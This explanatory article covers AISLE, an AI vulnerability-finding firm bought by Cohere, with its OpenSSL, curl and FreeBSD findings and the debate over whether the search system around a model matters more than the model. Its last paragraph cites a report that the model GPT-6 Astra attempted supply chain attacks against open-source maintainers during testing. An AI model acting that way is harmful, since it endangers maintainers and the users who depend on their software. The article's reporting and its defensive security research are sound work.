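# AISLE, its founders and its AI search for software vulnerabilities

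## The company, its three founders and the sale to Cohere

AISLE is a security company from Prague and San Francisco that uses AI models to find software flaws and write fixes for them. On 13 November 2026 Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments, announced that it had completed its purchase of AISLE. It did not disclose the terms. AISLE's team of about 50 is joining Cohere's workforce of more than 800, according to Scott (2026), in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*.

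The company became known for reporting flaws in OpenSSL and curl, free software that much of the internet relies on, and for arguing that the search system around an AI model matters more than the model. When Cohere announced the deal in October, it said AISLE had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in over 100 codebases in its first year. That count comes from AISLE, and Cohere, as the buyer, has reasons to repeat it, but outsiders do check the individual findings.

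### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and CVEs

A picture file states its width and height, and a phone's photo app uses those numbers to set aside memory before it loads the picture. If the programmer forgot to check them, a file with false numbers can make the app write past the end of that memory. Ordinary photos never cause trouble, but someone who deliberately builds such a file and sends it to a stranger may be able to crash the app or, in the worst case, run code on the phone. The missing check is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The doctored picture is an exploit, a working attack built on that flaw. AISLE lists a similar real flaw among its discoveries, in FFmpeg, a free program that many other programs use to handle video. One of FFmpeg's decoders failed to check the output dimensions.

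The flaw is a zero-day as long as the app's makers do not know about it, because they have had no days to fix it. People use the term in two ways. RIA, the Estonian government's information security agency, applies it in *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities* to cases in which attackers broke into systems before anyone had published the flaw. AISLE applies it to any flaw that was unknown until its system found it, whether or not the flaw ever harmed anyone.

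Suppose a researcher finds the photo app's flaw before any criminal does. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. They check whether the flaw is real and, if it is, prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details. Attackers can read those details too, and use them against any phone that has not installed the update. RIA noted that attackers in 2025 were still using vulnerabilities that had been public for years, on machines whose owners had never installed the fixes.

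A published flaw usually gets a CVE, a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number. CVE-2025-10230 is a flaw in the file-sharing software Samba that had been in the code for 13 years before AISLE reported it. Only organisations authorised by the CVE Program can assign CVEs. AISLE became one of them in July 2026, and AISLE (2026) described its authority as covering vulnerabilities in its own products. That is narrower than some press accounts suggested, and it does not let the company assign CVEs to flaws it finds in other people's code.

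Severity is rated separately, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and how much damage would follow. Scores from 7 count as high and from 9 as critical. The Samba flaw scored 10, and the FFmpeg flaw with the unchecked dimensions has an 8.5 on AISLE's list. Some projects, including OpenSSL, use words instead of numbers. A CVE by itself is evidence that a flaw exists but is little indication of how much it matters, and the same is true of a total in the hundreds. Researchers and companies reported more than 48,000 vulnerabilities worldwide in 2025, by RIA's count.

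### The founders

Ondřej Vlček, AISLE's chief executive, previously ran the Czech antivirus maker Avast and became president of Gen Digital, formed when Avast merged with the American firm NortonLifeLock in 2022. In its launch announcement, AISLE (2025) credited him with more than two decades in the industry.

Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer, had led security at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, at Avast and at the American security firm Rapid7. As a chief information security officer, she was responsible for her employer's own defences. People in that job would buy a product like AISLE's, and they inherit the long lists of unrepaired flaws that it is supposed to shorten.

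Stanislav Fort, the chief scientist, is the AI researcher among the three founders. He held research posts at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Earlier, as a doctoral student at Stanford, he was in the 2020 class of the AI Fellowship, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded to PhD students in machine learning.

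Much of Fort's earlier work dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often pictures, that somebody has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but an AI model changes its answer completely. A simple classifier might score a picture by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each change is small, but even a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and all the shifts raise the score. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can still calculate which way to move each pixel value to push the answer towards the wrong class (the gradient), and follow that direction step by step.

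In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a way to defend image classifiers against pictures altered to fool them. They fed the network several versions of each picture at once, at different resolutions and with random noise, so that an attack had to work on all of them. They also used predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one, because they found that changes designed to fool the last layer often left the intermediate predictions intact. They combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which cancels out the highest scores and then takes a middle value for each class, to keep one overconfident layer from dominating the result. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, they reported about 48% accuracy under a standard battery of attacks that could change each pixel value by at most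 8 steps out of 255. This was better than the best specialised defence of the time, and they achieved it without training the network on attacked pictures, the usual defence, which takes a lot of computation.

The defence did not hold up under independent testing by Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues. Their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first appeared later in 2024. It found that the random noise and the method of combining predictions hid the gradient that standard attacks rely on, so those attacks failed even though the network itself was still easy to fool. Attacks adapted to the defence cut its accuracy to less than a third of the earlier level on both CIFAR-100 and the easier CIFAR-10. Defences in this field have often failed in the same way. The episode concerns only image classifiers and has no bearing on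 whether a software flaw that AISLE reports is real.

### Founding, backers and products

Cohere says AISLE was founded in 2024, while BNN Bloomberg reports in *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026) that Vlček started it in 2025. The Czech journalist Iva Brejlová writes in *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize* that the founders worked in secret for about a year before they went public. On that account, the work began in 2024, and the later date refers to the public launch on 16 October 2025.

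AISLE named four angel investors at its launch: Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google; Thomas Wolf, chief scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models; Olivier Pomel, chief executive of the monitoring company Datadog; and Aparna Chennapragada, chief product officer at Microsoft. The announcement did not include the amounts they invested.

The original product handles flaws from discovery to repair. The system reads a customer's code and keeps an up-to-date model of everything the customer runs, including third-party software. It looks for both unknown flaws and published ones that the customer has not yet patched. It then triages them, separating real flaws from false alarms and serious ones from minor ones. A February 2026 post on AISLE's *Blog* describes how the system handled a flaw that had been public since 2021. The system collected what was known about attacks on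 the flaw, checked whether the program could reach the faulty code, and produced a tested patch. Checking reachability saves the most labour, because a program can contain a faulty component without ever calling the faulty part.

The system simulates the fix to see whether it would break anything else, then sends it to the customer's programmers as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that they can accept or reject. AISLE said in the headline of its announcement that this shortens repairs from weeks "to minutes", but in the text below it wrote "days/minutes". The announcement included no customer measurements to support either claim.

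AISLE PRO, released around the beginning of March 2026, checks each proposed change to a project on GitHub, the site where most open-source development takes place, so that flaws can be caught before they enter the code. In October the company added proofs that a given flaw is exploitable and a firewall that looks for malicious code in the outside packages a program downloads. According to AISLE's *Newsroom*, the firewall took three minutes on 21 October to spot code for stealing login details in a newly published version of LiteLLM, a package that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. On 9 November, AISLE released a connection that lets programmers use its tools from within AI coding assistants.

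Snapshot, announced on 10 June 2026, is the product that best explains the later sale. It is a quick scan that runs inside a customer's private cloud, on the customer's own machines, or on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. AISLE said that source code and security data never leave the customer's control, which a bank or a defence ministry may require. A scanner on an air-gapped network cannot send code to a model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers, so it is limited to models that the customer can host. Vlček had begun to argue in public that security teams should want this kind of control in any case. Cohere similarly sells its language models for use in private clouds and on isolated networks, under the label "sovereign AI".

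### From letter of intent to Cohere Cyber

Brejlová reported that, according to a LinkedIn post by Vlček, the talks between AISLE and Cohere grew out of work with a customer, during which the teams noticed that their technologies fitted together. On 15 October 2026 the companies announced a letter of intent, a document in which two parties set out a deal they intend to conclude. Cohere therefore called the deal a "proposed agreement", and in BNN Bloomberg's coverage it gave no price, structure or closing date.

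The sale closed within a month. In a farewell post to customers on 10 November, "Goodbye AISLE, Hello Cohere Cyber", AISLE described the formal acquisition as already done and said it would serve them under the new name from that day. On 13 November, Cohere announced that the deal was complete. It also announced the purchase of cubic, a London start-up whose AI reviews code.

All three founders have senior posts at Cohere. Vlček is senior vice president and runs Cohere Cyber, the new cybersecurity business. Baloo is chief information security officer for all of Cohere, which introduced her as the first person in that post. Brejlová, in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle*, says she is also CIO, but Cohere's announcements mention only the security role. Fort is vice president for AI security. He leads research on that subject and also joins the group that builds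 and trains Cohere's main models, where he is to work with Ivan Zhang, Cohere's co-founder and technical chief.

Fort's double role reflects what Cohere hopes to get from the purchase besides a product. In its October announcement, Cohere said security problems are useful for testing and improving future models because they are difficult and verifiable. A maintainer can confirm or reject a reported flaw, and often the program visibly crashes on the input in question, so a developer can tell whether the model was right, which isn't possible for many interesting tasks. The sale also changes AISLE's position in the argument over models, because AISLE had built its search system on widely available models from other companies, and its new owner has its own models to promote.

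Cohere plans a "substantial long-term investment" in Prague and wants to make the city its global centre for AI cybersecurity. It has not given a figure for the investment. When Vlček announced that the deal was complete, he singled out the benefit to Czech technology, but Brejlová pointed out that he did not say how many people the new division would employ.

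## The vulnerabilities AISLE found in OpenSSL, curl and FreeBSD

AISLE first ran its system on OpenSSL in August 2025. OpenSSL handles the certificates, key agreement and encryption for most HTTPS websites, and operating systems, cloud services and many smaller programs include it too. Researchers have been checking its code for more than two decades, so most of the obvious mistakes are gone. By the end of October 2025, only four OpenSSL flaws had a CVE number from that year, and AISLE had reported three of them, according to *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025).

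### Twenty flaws in OpenSSL

AISLE's system found the three OpenSSL vulnerabilities between 9 and 16 August 2025, and OpenSSL published them with the fixes on 30 September. The oldest, from 2009, was in the code that unpacks messages encrypted with a password. A faulty length check there could let the program read and write a few bytes outside the memory set aside for the message. Few systems use such messages, and OpenSSL rated the flaw Moderate.

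Another Moderate flaw was a timing leak. On 64-bit ARM processors, the time OpenSSL took to compute an SM2 signature varied slightly with secret values. An attacker who timed many signatures very precisely could in principle have worked out the private key. The remaining flaw, rated Low, could crash a program that used an unusual web address with a particular network setting. OpenSSL fixed it with one line of code that AISLE proposed.

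On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 more vulnerabilities in one release, one of High severity, one Moderate and ten Low. AISLE had reported all 12, which Tomas Mraz, chief technology officer of the OpenSSL Foundation, confirmed in a statement that AISLE published.

*OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) shows that six of the reports, including the one about the High flaw, arrived within four days in mid-December. AISLE shares one of the 12 credits with Hamza, from Metadust, who independently reported the Moderate flaw on 14 October 2025, about a month after Fort first did. The advisory also confirms AISLE's claim that OpenSSL adopted its fixes for five of the flaws. It lists AISLE researchers as developers of exactly five fixes, including one they wrote with Neil Horman of the OpenSSL team.

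AISLE also counted six flaws that it found in new OpenSSL code. The maintainers fixed them before releasing the code, so the flaws never reached users or received CVEs.

AISLE shared more of the credit for the next large batch, on 7 April 2026. The company announced that it had uncovered five of the seven vulnerabilities, and OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, names AISLE researchers as finders of five. They are the only finders of two. They share one, CVE-2026-28386, with Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, who also worked with them on the fix. Another has eight listed finders, including people from the Chinese technology company Tencent, Seoul National University and the security firm Praetorian. All five of AISLE's flaws were rated Low severity. Simo Sorce of the software company Red Hat found the only Moderate one.

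AISLE announced 20 OpenSSL zero-days in six months, counting all three batches. The total is correct and consists of one High-severity flaw, three Moderate and 16 Low. AISLE shares credit with others for at least four of them. Eight people reported the same missing check before a fix came out, so OpenSSL would almost certainly have learned of it without AISLE. That is less certain for the January batch, because AISLE was the only one to report nearly all of those flaws, in code that many experts had already read.

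### The High flaw, CVE-2025-15467

The most serious of the 20 concerns the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a format that secure email uses for encrypted and signed messages. Modern encryption methods for these messages, such as AES-GCM, hide the content and attach a tag, a short value computed with the secret key that exposes any tampering. They also need an initialization vector (IV), a value that makes identical messages look different once encrypted. The IV is not secret, so the sender includes it in the message.

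The receiving program has to copy the IV out of the message before it can decrypt anything. OpenSSL copied it into a fixed-size space on the stack, the memory where a running program keeps its temporary values, without checking that it would fit. An overlong IV would overwrite the memory after that space. This could crash the program, and Mraz warned that an attacker might also be able to run code on the machine, depending on the protections built into the operating system and the program. The attacker did not need a valid key, because OpenSSL copied the IV before it checked the tag.

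A program was exposed if it used an affected version of OpenSSL (3.0 or 3.3 to 3.6) to read messages in CMS or the related PKCS#7 format from untrusted sources. The clearest case is software that handles encrypted email. Ordinary HTTPS connections don't carry such messages. Versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 did not have the flaw. The January advisory mentioned only one type of CMS message that could trigger it, AuthEnvelopedData, but OpenSSL's current entry adds a second, EnvelopedData.

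OpenSSL rated the flaw High, its second-highest level, but the flaw scores a critical 9.8 on CVSS, the usual numerical scale. The two ratings measure different things. The basic CVSS formula assigns 9.8 to a flaw that anyone can reach over a network, with no login or help from the victim, and that could give the attacker full control. It doesn't account for how many programs use the faulty feature.

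OpenSSL's maintainers do take that into account. The Moderate flaw in the same January release could also overflow the stack and might have let an attacker run code. But Mraz rated it lower because it was in the handling of PKCS#12 files, which people mostly use to store their own private keys and which programs rarely accept from strangers.

The curl project does not issue CVSS scores. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that when a project leaves out the score, an outside body, currently the American cybersecurity agency CISA, adds one. The score listed for a curl flaw may therefore come from people who know much less about the code than its maintainers do.

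### curl from June to October 2026

curl transfers data over the internet, either as a command that people type or as a library, libcurl, inside other software. Apple has included curl in every version of macOS since September 2001, as Stenberg noted in *25 years on Apple computers* (2026). Most people who depend on it have never heard of it.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described how the curl project judges reports. A security team, then seven experienced maintainers, quickly dismissed most of them and moved ordinary bugs to the public list. It accepted a small fraction as vulnerabilities and agreed on a severity with the reporter. The project also issues its own CVEs. GCVE's *CVE-2026-9545*, for example, lists curl as the assigner. AISLE therefore cannot issue a CVE for a flaw it reports in curl.

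By June 2026, AISLE had already found five curl vulnerabilities that were assigned CVEs. It also found six of the 18 new ones announced with that month's curl release, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl. By AISLE's own count, the next most successful organisation using an AI tool found three, and users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

The comparison that AISLE has advertised most came two months later. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Anthropic's Mythos, a restricted-access model known for finding vulnerabilities, could not find any more, and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. He did not say which version of Mythos he meant. AISLE then ran its system on curl, and a day later Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos 0, AISLE 29". By 28 August ten CVEs were pending, six of them from AISLE. Fort (2026)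 summed this up as "six to zero" in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

Mythos had already scanned curl's 176,000 lines of C in the spring, so its zero in August means only that it found nothing further. Stenberg concluded in May that the earlier scan had found one real vulnerability, as AISLE has acknowledged. But AISLE had also searched the same code before, which led to 11 CVEs, and it still found six more. Fort is also right that Stenberg published the zero before AISLE's results existed, so nobody could have arranged the comparison afterwards. The test was still not controlled, because AISLE's engineers ran a system they had just improved, and nobody has published how much time or computing power either side used.

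All six flaws were rated Low, and curl still contained a more serious one. On 15 September, less than two weeks after Fort published "six to zero", Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The curl team rated it High. Stenberg had written in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that curl had published only two High flaws since 2021, and in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) he called this one among the worst in a long time. Every curl release since February 2025 had contained it, according to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026). It was therefore in the code in August, when Mythos found nothing and AISLE sent its 29 reports.

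AISLE later wrote that the curl team had judged the other 23 reports to be valid, low-level bugs, apart from one false positive. But in his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026, Stenberg wrote that the team had stopped assessing reports a few days before the release to prepare the new version. A long queue remained, most of it from AISLE, and the team already knew that it included some real vulnerabilities, so a few of the 23 may have become CVEs in October. Fort dates three of the six successful reports to 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had posted the figure of 29. Either AISLE sent a list first and filed the formal reports later, or those three were never among the 29.

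Stenberg then asked AISLE for a full audit. The next release, on 14 October, fixed 24 vulnerabilities, 18 of which AISLE had found. The Anthropic flaw was the only one of High severity, and the other 23, including all of AISLE's, were Low.

In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credited the company with 35 published CVEs in curl, more than any other group or individual has found. His *curl 8.23.0* (2026) lists 239 security fixes over the project's almost thirty years, so AISLE accounts for roughly one in seven. Stenberg wrote that he had "nothing but positive experiences" of working with AISLE, and he praised the accuracy of its findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them.

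In September AISLE also gave the curl project a separate list of 160 problems that it had found during its scans but did not consider vulnerabilities. Many came with a proposed fix. Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September 2026 described most of the problems as genuine bugs that the team wanted to fix in its own time. By then, Joshua Rogers of AISLE had become the fourth most frequent contributor of code changes to curl that year. Such contributions may help a maintainer more than another Low CVE, since someone has to write the repairs.

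### FreeBSD and Linux

The result was much closer for FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers and network equipment. AISLE and Anthropic each had three security advisories in April 2026, counting one from March, so a single advisory more or less would have put one of them ahead.

There is no comparable count for Linux, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), answered Stenberg's August post by saying he was seeing the same thing. "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow", he wrote. Kroah-Hartman receives such reports from many sources and has no obvious reason to flatter AISLE. But he gave no figures, and he was reacting to an early tally for curl that included reports nobody had yet assessed.

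### What a CVE count measures

By April 2026, AISLE had been credited with about 180 CVEs. Its public list had 261 in July, and in October *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs* (2026), a company press release, reported more than 500 validated findings. AISLE cannot assign CVEs to other people's code, so each CVE required a decision by an outsider. This is good evidence that the flaws exist, and better evidence than most companies can offer for their AI products. It is strongest for projects such as OpenSSL and curl, where people who know the code well make the decision.

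The total is a weaker guide to how dangerous the flaws are. In July, AISLE classed 115 of its 261 CVEs (44%) as High or Critical. Only one of its 20 CVEs in OpenSSL was High, and all 24 in the September and October releases of curl were Low, so most of the severe findings must come from other software. In April alone, AISLE announced 38 CVEs in OpenEMR, a medical records program, and 24 in WeKan, a tool for organising projects, with three critical flaws in each. Those 62 CVEs are equal to almost a quarter of the July total. Finding a critical flaw in medical records software is useful because the flaw can do real harm, but it is probably much easier than finding a Low flaw in OpenSSL, and each adds one to the total.

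Maintainers can also change what they count as a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email in November. The team confirmed five, all Low, and classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as no bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The confirmation rate was 11%, compared with 21% for AISLE's 29 reports in August if only the first six CVEs count. But Stenberg also explained that curl had raised its threshold for a Low vulnerability, and that far-fetched cases now often get no CVE. Some of AISLE's August findings might not have passed in November, so the two rates can't be used to rank the tools.

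The project also changed its procedure. Since 26 October it has wanted people to report Low and Medium flaws publicly instead of privately, which suggests that the team doesn't expect attackers to rush to use them.

AISLE's total grew while other reporters' totals were growing too. In May the curl maintainers estimated that they might publish 55 CVEs in 2026. By the middle of September they had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, and Stenberg wondered in his newsletter of 18 September 2026 whether the year would end below 80. AISLE caused much of that increase, but other people were also sending reports found with AI tools, so AISLE's count would have risen even if the company had only kept pace with the field.

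Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, so even a large count of them is a poor measure of how many attacks the finder prevented. AISLE's count also excludes some of the most useful finds, such as the six OpenSSL flaws that it caught before release, so they never put users at risk.

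## Whether the search system matters more than the model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. To show the model's skill, it cited discoveries that included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. Within two days Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recognise much of what Mythos had found, if they were shown the right code. He argues that a model's skill at security tasks doesn't rise smoothly with its size or price, a pattern he calls the "jagged frontier". He concludes from this that the search system matters more than the model inside it.

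### Scanning, detection, triage and patching

Fort divides the work into stages. Scanning selects which parts of a large codebase to examine closely, detection finds what is wrong in a given piece of code, triage removes the false positives, and patching fixes the remaining bugs. A model can be good at one stage and poor at another, so a search system can give each stage to whichever model does it well and cheaply, and spend the savings on reading more code. Anthropic's search also had a system around the model. Mythos first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the search began with the highest-ranked files.

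The case for cheap models rests on repetition and coverage. If a model detects a certain flaw in one run out of three, five independent runs have a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, chance of detecting it at least once. But if the model never detects that kind of flaw, extra runs add only cost and false positives. Fort's argument therefore depends on how many important flaws a cheap model can detect at least some of the time.

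AISLE has published little about its commercial system. According to The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* (2026), the Snapshot product combines AI analysis of source code with fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. Snapshot picks a model for each task, including some of AISLE's own language models, optimised for security. AISLE claims a false positive rate under 5% and ten times the cost efficiency of Mythos, but The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified either figure.

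Fort says AISLE has used models from several companies, including Anthropic, and got its best results with non-Anthropic models, which he does not name. AISLE's record in OpenSSL and curl is therefore good evidence that its combination of system, models and staff works, but not of how much the system contributes. The experiments Fort published in April are more useful for judging that.

### Eight cheap models and two old flaws

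The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was in the code that shares files over a network. One function didn't check the length of incoming data, the same kind of mistake as in OpenSSL's High-severity flaw. Fort gave that function to eight cheap models and explained that the data came from the network. Each model could reply only once and had no tools. All eight found the flaw, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each word it processes.

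The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Computers number the data they send over a connection, and the numbers eventually run out and start again from zero. OpenBSD's code compared two of these numbers incorrectly when they were about half the range apart, so spotting the flaw took several steps of arithmetic. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the full explanation. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

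The OpenBSD prompt also helped the models by telling them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around. Fort disclosed the hints and described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He replied that a good search system would supply similar context by itself. Such a system could plausibly choose which function to examine, but telling the model to check for wraparound is already a large part of detecting the bug.

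Fort's other evidence for jaggedness was a short Java program that looks vulnerable but is safe. It puts the user's text into a list and, after some shuffling, takes out a harmless fixed word instead. Fort tested more than 25 models and described the results as close to inverse scaling, with small models beating large ones. The results are uneven, as Fort says, but they don't show that smaller models are better. GPT-OSS-20b answered correctly, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b and several expensive models did not. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three runs and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three, and among the 13 Anthropic models tested, only the recent Opus 4.6 gave a clearly correct answer.

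### Why false positives matter so much

After Fort published the study, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the old code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code reported a flaw that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

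Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are vulnerable. A model that reports all ten, but also two thirds of the safe ones, produces 6,670 reports, of which 6,660 are wrong. A maintainer would have to read an average of 667 reports for each real flaw. If p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, s the chance that the model reports a vulnerable one, and f the chance that it reports a safe one, then the share of reports that are real is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). Because p is tiny in mature software, f matters far more than s. Even if f were 1%, the model would produce about 100 false reports alongside the ten real ones.

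The two-thirds rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code. A newly patched function is an unusually hard test because it differs from the vulnerable version only in one added check. Most functions in a program contain nothing so suspicious.

AISLE claims a false positive rate under 5%, but The Next Web's account does not make clear whether that is the share of safe functions wrongly reported or the share of reports that are wrong. The rate would be impressive only if it was the share of reports, since 5% would then mean about one false report for every 19 real ones. If the system wrongly reported 5% of safe functions, the same program would produce about 500 false reports.

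Fort took the false positives as further evidence that the system is essential, because something has to filter them out. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the study, objected that AISLE had not demonstrated those later steps.

### nano-analyzer

About a week after the first study, AISLE released nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple scanner that anyone can download. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes three stages:

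1. A cheap model writes a security briefing on each file, covering what the code does, where outside data enters it and which memory spaces have a fixed size.
2. The model reads the file again with that briefing and a few worked examples, and lists possible flaws.
3. The model reviews each suspected flaw over several sceptical rounds. It can search the rest of the code, for instance for a length check elsewhere, and a last call to a model settles the matter.

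The scanner never runs the code it examines. It reads every file, so no model decides what to read next. By default it uses GPT-5.4-nano, which was OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. That model could find decades-old flaws but couldn't reliably format its answers as requested, so Fort's team had to write a lot of code to read its output.

Fort tried six models on the FreeBSD file that contained CVE-2026-4747, using the versions from before and after the fix. Three of the models had also been in the patched-code test, which allows a rough comparison.

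| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: false positives after the fix | nano-analyzer: flaw found | nano-analyzer: false positives after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

False positives fell from four in nine to one in nine, but detection also fell, from nine in nine to six in nine. Some of that loss probably came from the harder task, since nano-analyzer had to read the whole 1,653-line file. The drop in false positives came entirely from GPT-OSS-20b. The table supports the idea that triage helps a weak model, but three runs per model are too few to measure by how much.

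Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of reports survived triage. His team sorted them by the scanner's confidence score and closely reviewed the top 30 to 40 with AI coding assistants. They found two bugs in the same part of the code as CVE-2026-4747, one of which the FreeBSD maintainer Rick Macklem confirmed. They also found a 26-year-old memory flaw elsewhere, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating when Fort wrote. Model fees totaled less than $100 for this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the smaller experiments, not counting the reviewers' time.

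The run shows that a very cheap scan can lead people to new bugs in well-studied software. It doesn't show how many bugs the scan misses, or how many of the reports ranked too low to be read were real. Fort argues that nano-analyzer would have caught CVE-2026-4747 in a scan of the whole kernel, because it treats each file independently. But the report would have had to both survive triage and rank among the 30 or 40 that somebody read.

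Fort wrote that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had reported from its 2025 searches, and some were missed by all six models. He chose one of the easier ones, CVE-2025-11187, for a further comparison. GPT-5.4-nano found it in one run of three and the full GPT-5.4 in all three. Fort concluded from the four comparisons that no single model is best on everything, but GPT-5.4, the most expensive of the six, made no mistakes in its 12 runs. GPT-OSS-120b made a mistake in only one run, at a small fraction of the price, so the results support his point about value for money better than his conclusion that no single model is best.

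### Outside replications

For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested whether five models could find the same two flaws. The five included the leading public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Semgrep gave each model a plain request to find the vulnerability and eight attempts at each task. Given the whole file, no model produced a fully correct answer for either flaw. Semgrep concluded that none of them could find the flaws "without extremely revealing hints".

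Semgrep's detailed results give Fort's argument more support. When the models saw only the faulty FreeBSD function, all three leading models identified the nature of the bug in every run. Semgrep also got better results by first picking out suspicious code with conventional tools than by giving a model the whole file, which is close to what Fort argues. The failures came from using a plain prompt, and they affected both expensive and cheap models.

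Semgrep and Fort both tested GPT-5.4. In Semgrep's test, which used the whole FreeBSD file and a plain prompt, the model named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. In Fort's test, which ran it inside nano-analyzer, it found the flaw in all three runs. The two tests scored answers differently, and Semgrep was stricter about what counted as the main finding. Still, this is about the closest the published results come to comparing systems using the same model.

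*System Over Model, Tested*, by the security researcher clearbluejar, independently reran nano-analyzer on the part of FreeBSD that contained CVE-2026-4747, about 50 files. The models were GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, both small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Both first runs missed the flaw. Gemma hallucinated a length check. GPT-OSS-20b reported the flaw but judged it valid in only one of three triage rounds, so the scanner dropped it.

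The misses were partly bad luck. In repeated tests, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived triage in 11 of 14 attempts. False positives were a more persistent problem. Gemma's first run ended with 30 supposedly valid findings, but the researcher read them all and found only one real defect. An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four.

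This is good evidence for Fort's view, because the researcher improved the results without changing the model. But the evidence is incomplete, because Gemma's original 30 findings did not include CVE-2026-4747. The researcher had to give it to the new stage separately, and the stage kept it in all five tests. The researcher also teaches a paid course on building such systems.

Other replications give mixed evidence. In *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, a researcher described using public models, including the open-weight GLM 5.1, to reproduce the kind of findings Mythos made and to discover new zero-days. The researcher credited the system that directed the models. But in Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw, while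 only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD one. The choice of model seems to matter more when the flaw is subtle.

### The evidence for Mythos, and who has an interest

None of these replications measured how many unknown flaws Mythos would find in the same code with the same effort. Some of its users' results suggest that it was a real advance. Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April 2026. XBOW, a company that builds AI for security testing, found Mythos substantially better than earlier models at identifying possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. But XBOW thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes. Building working exploits is a separate skill, and Fort accepts that it may depend more on the model. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers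 in Testing* that Mythos scored far above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a test of this skill, before GPT-6 Astra reached 100%.

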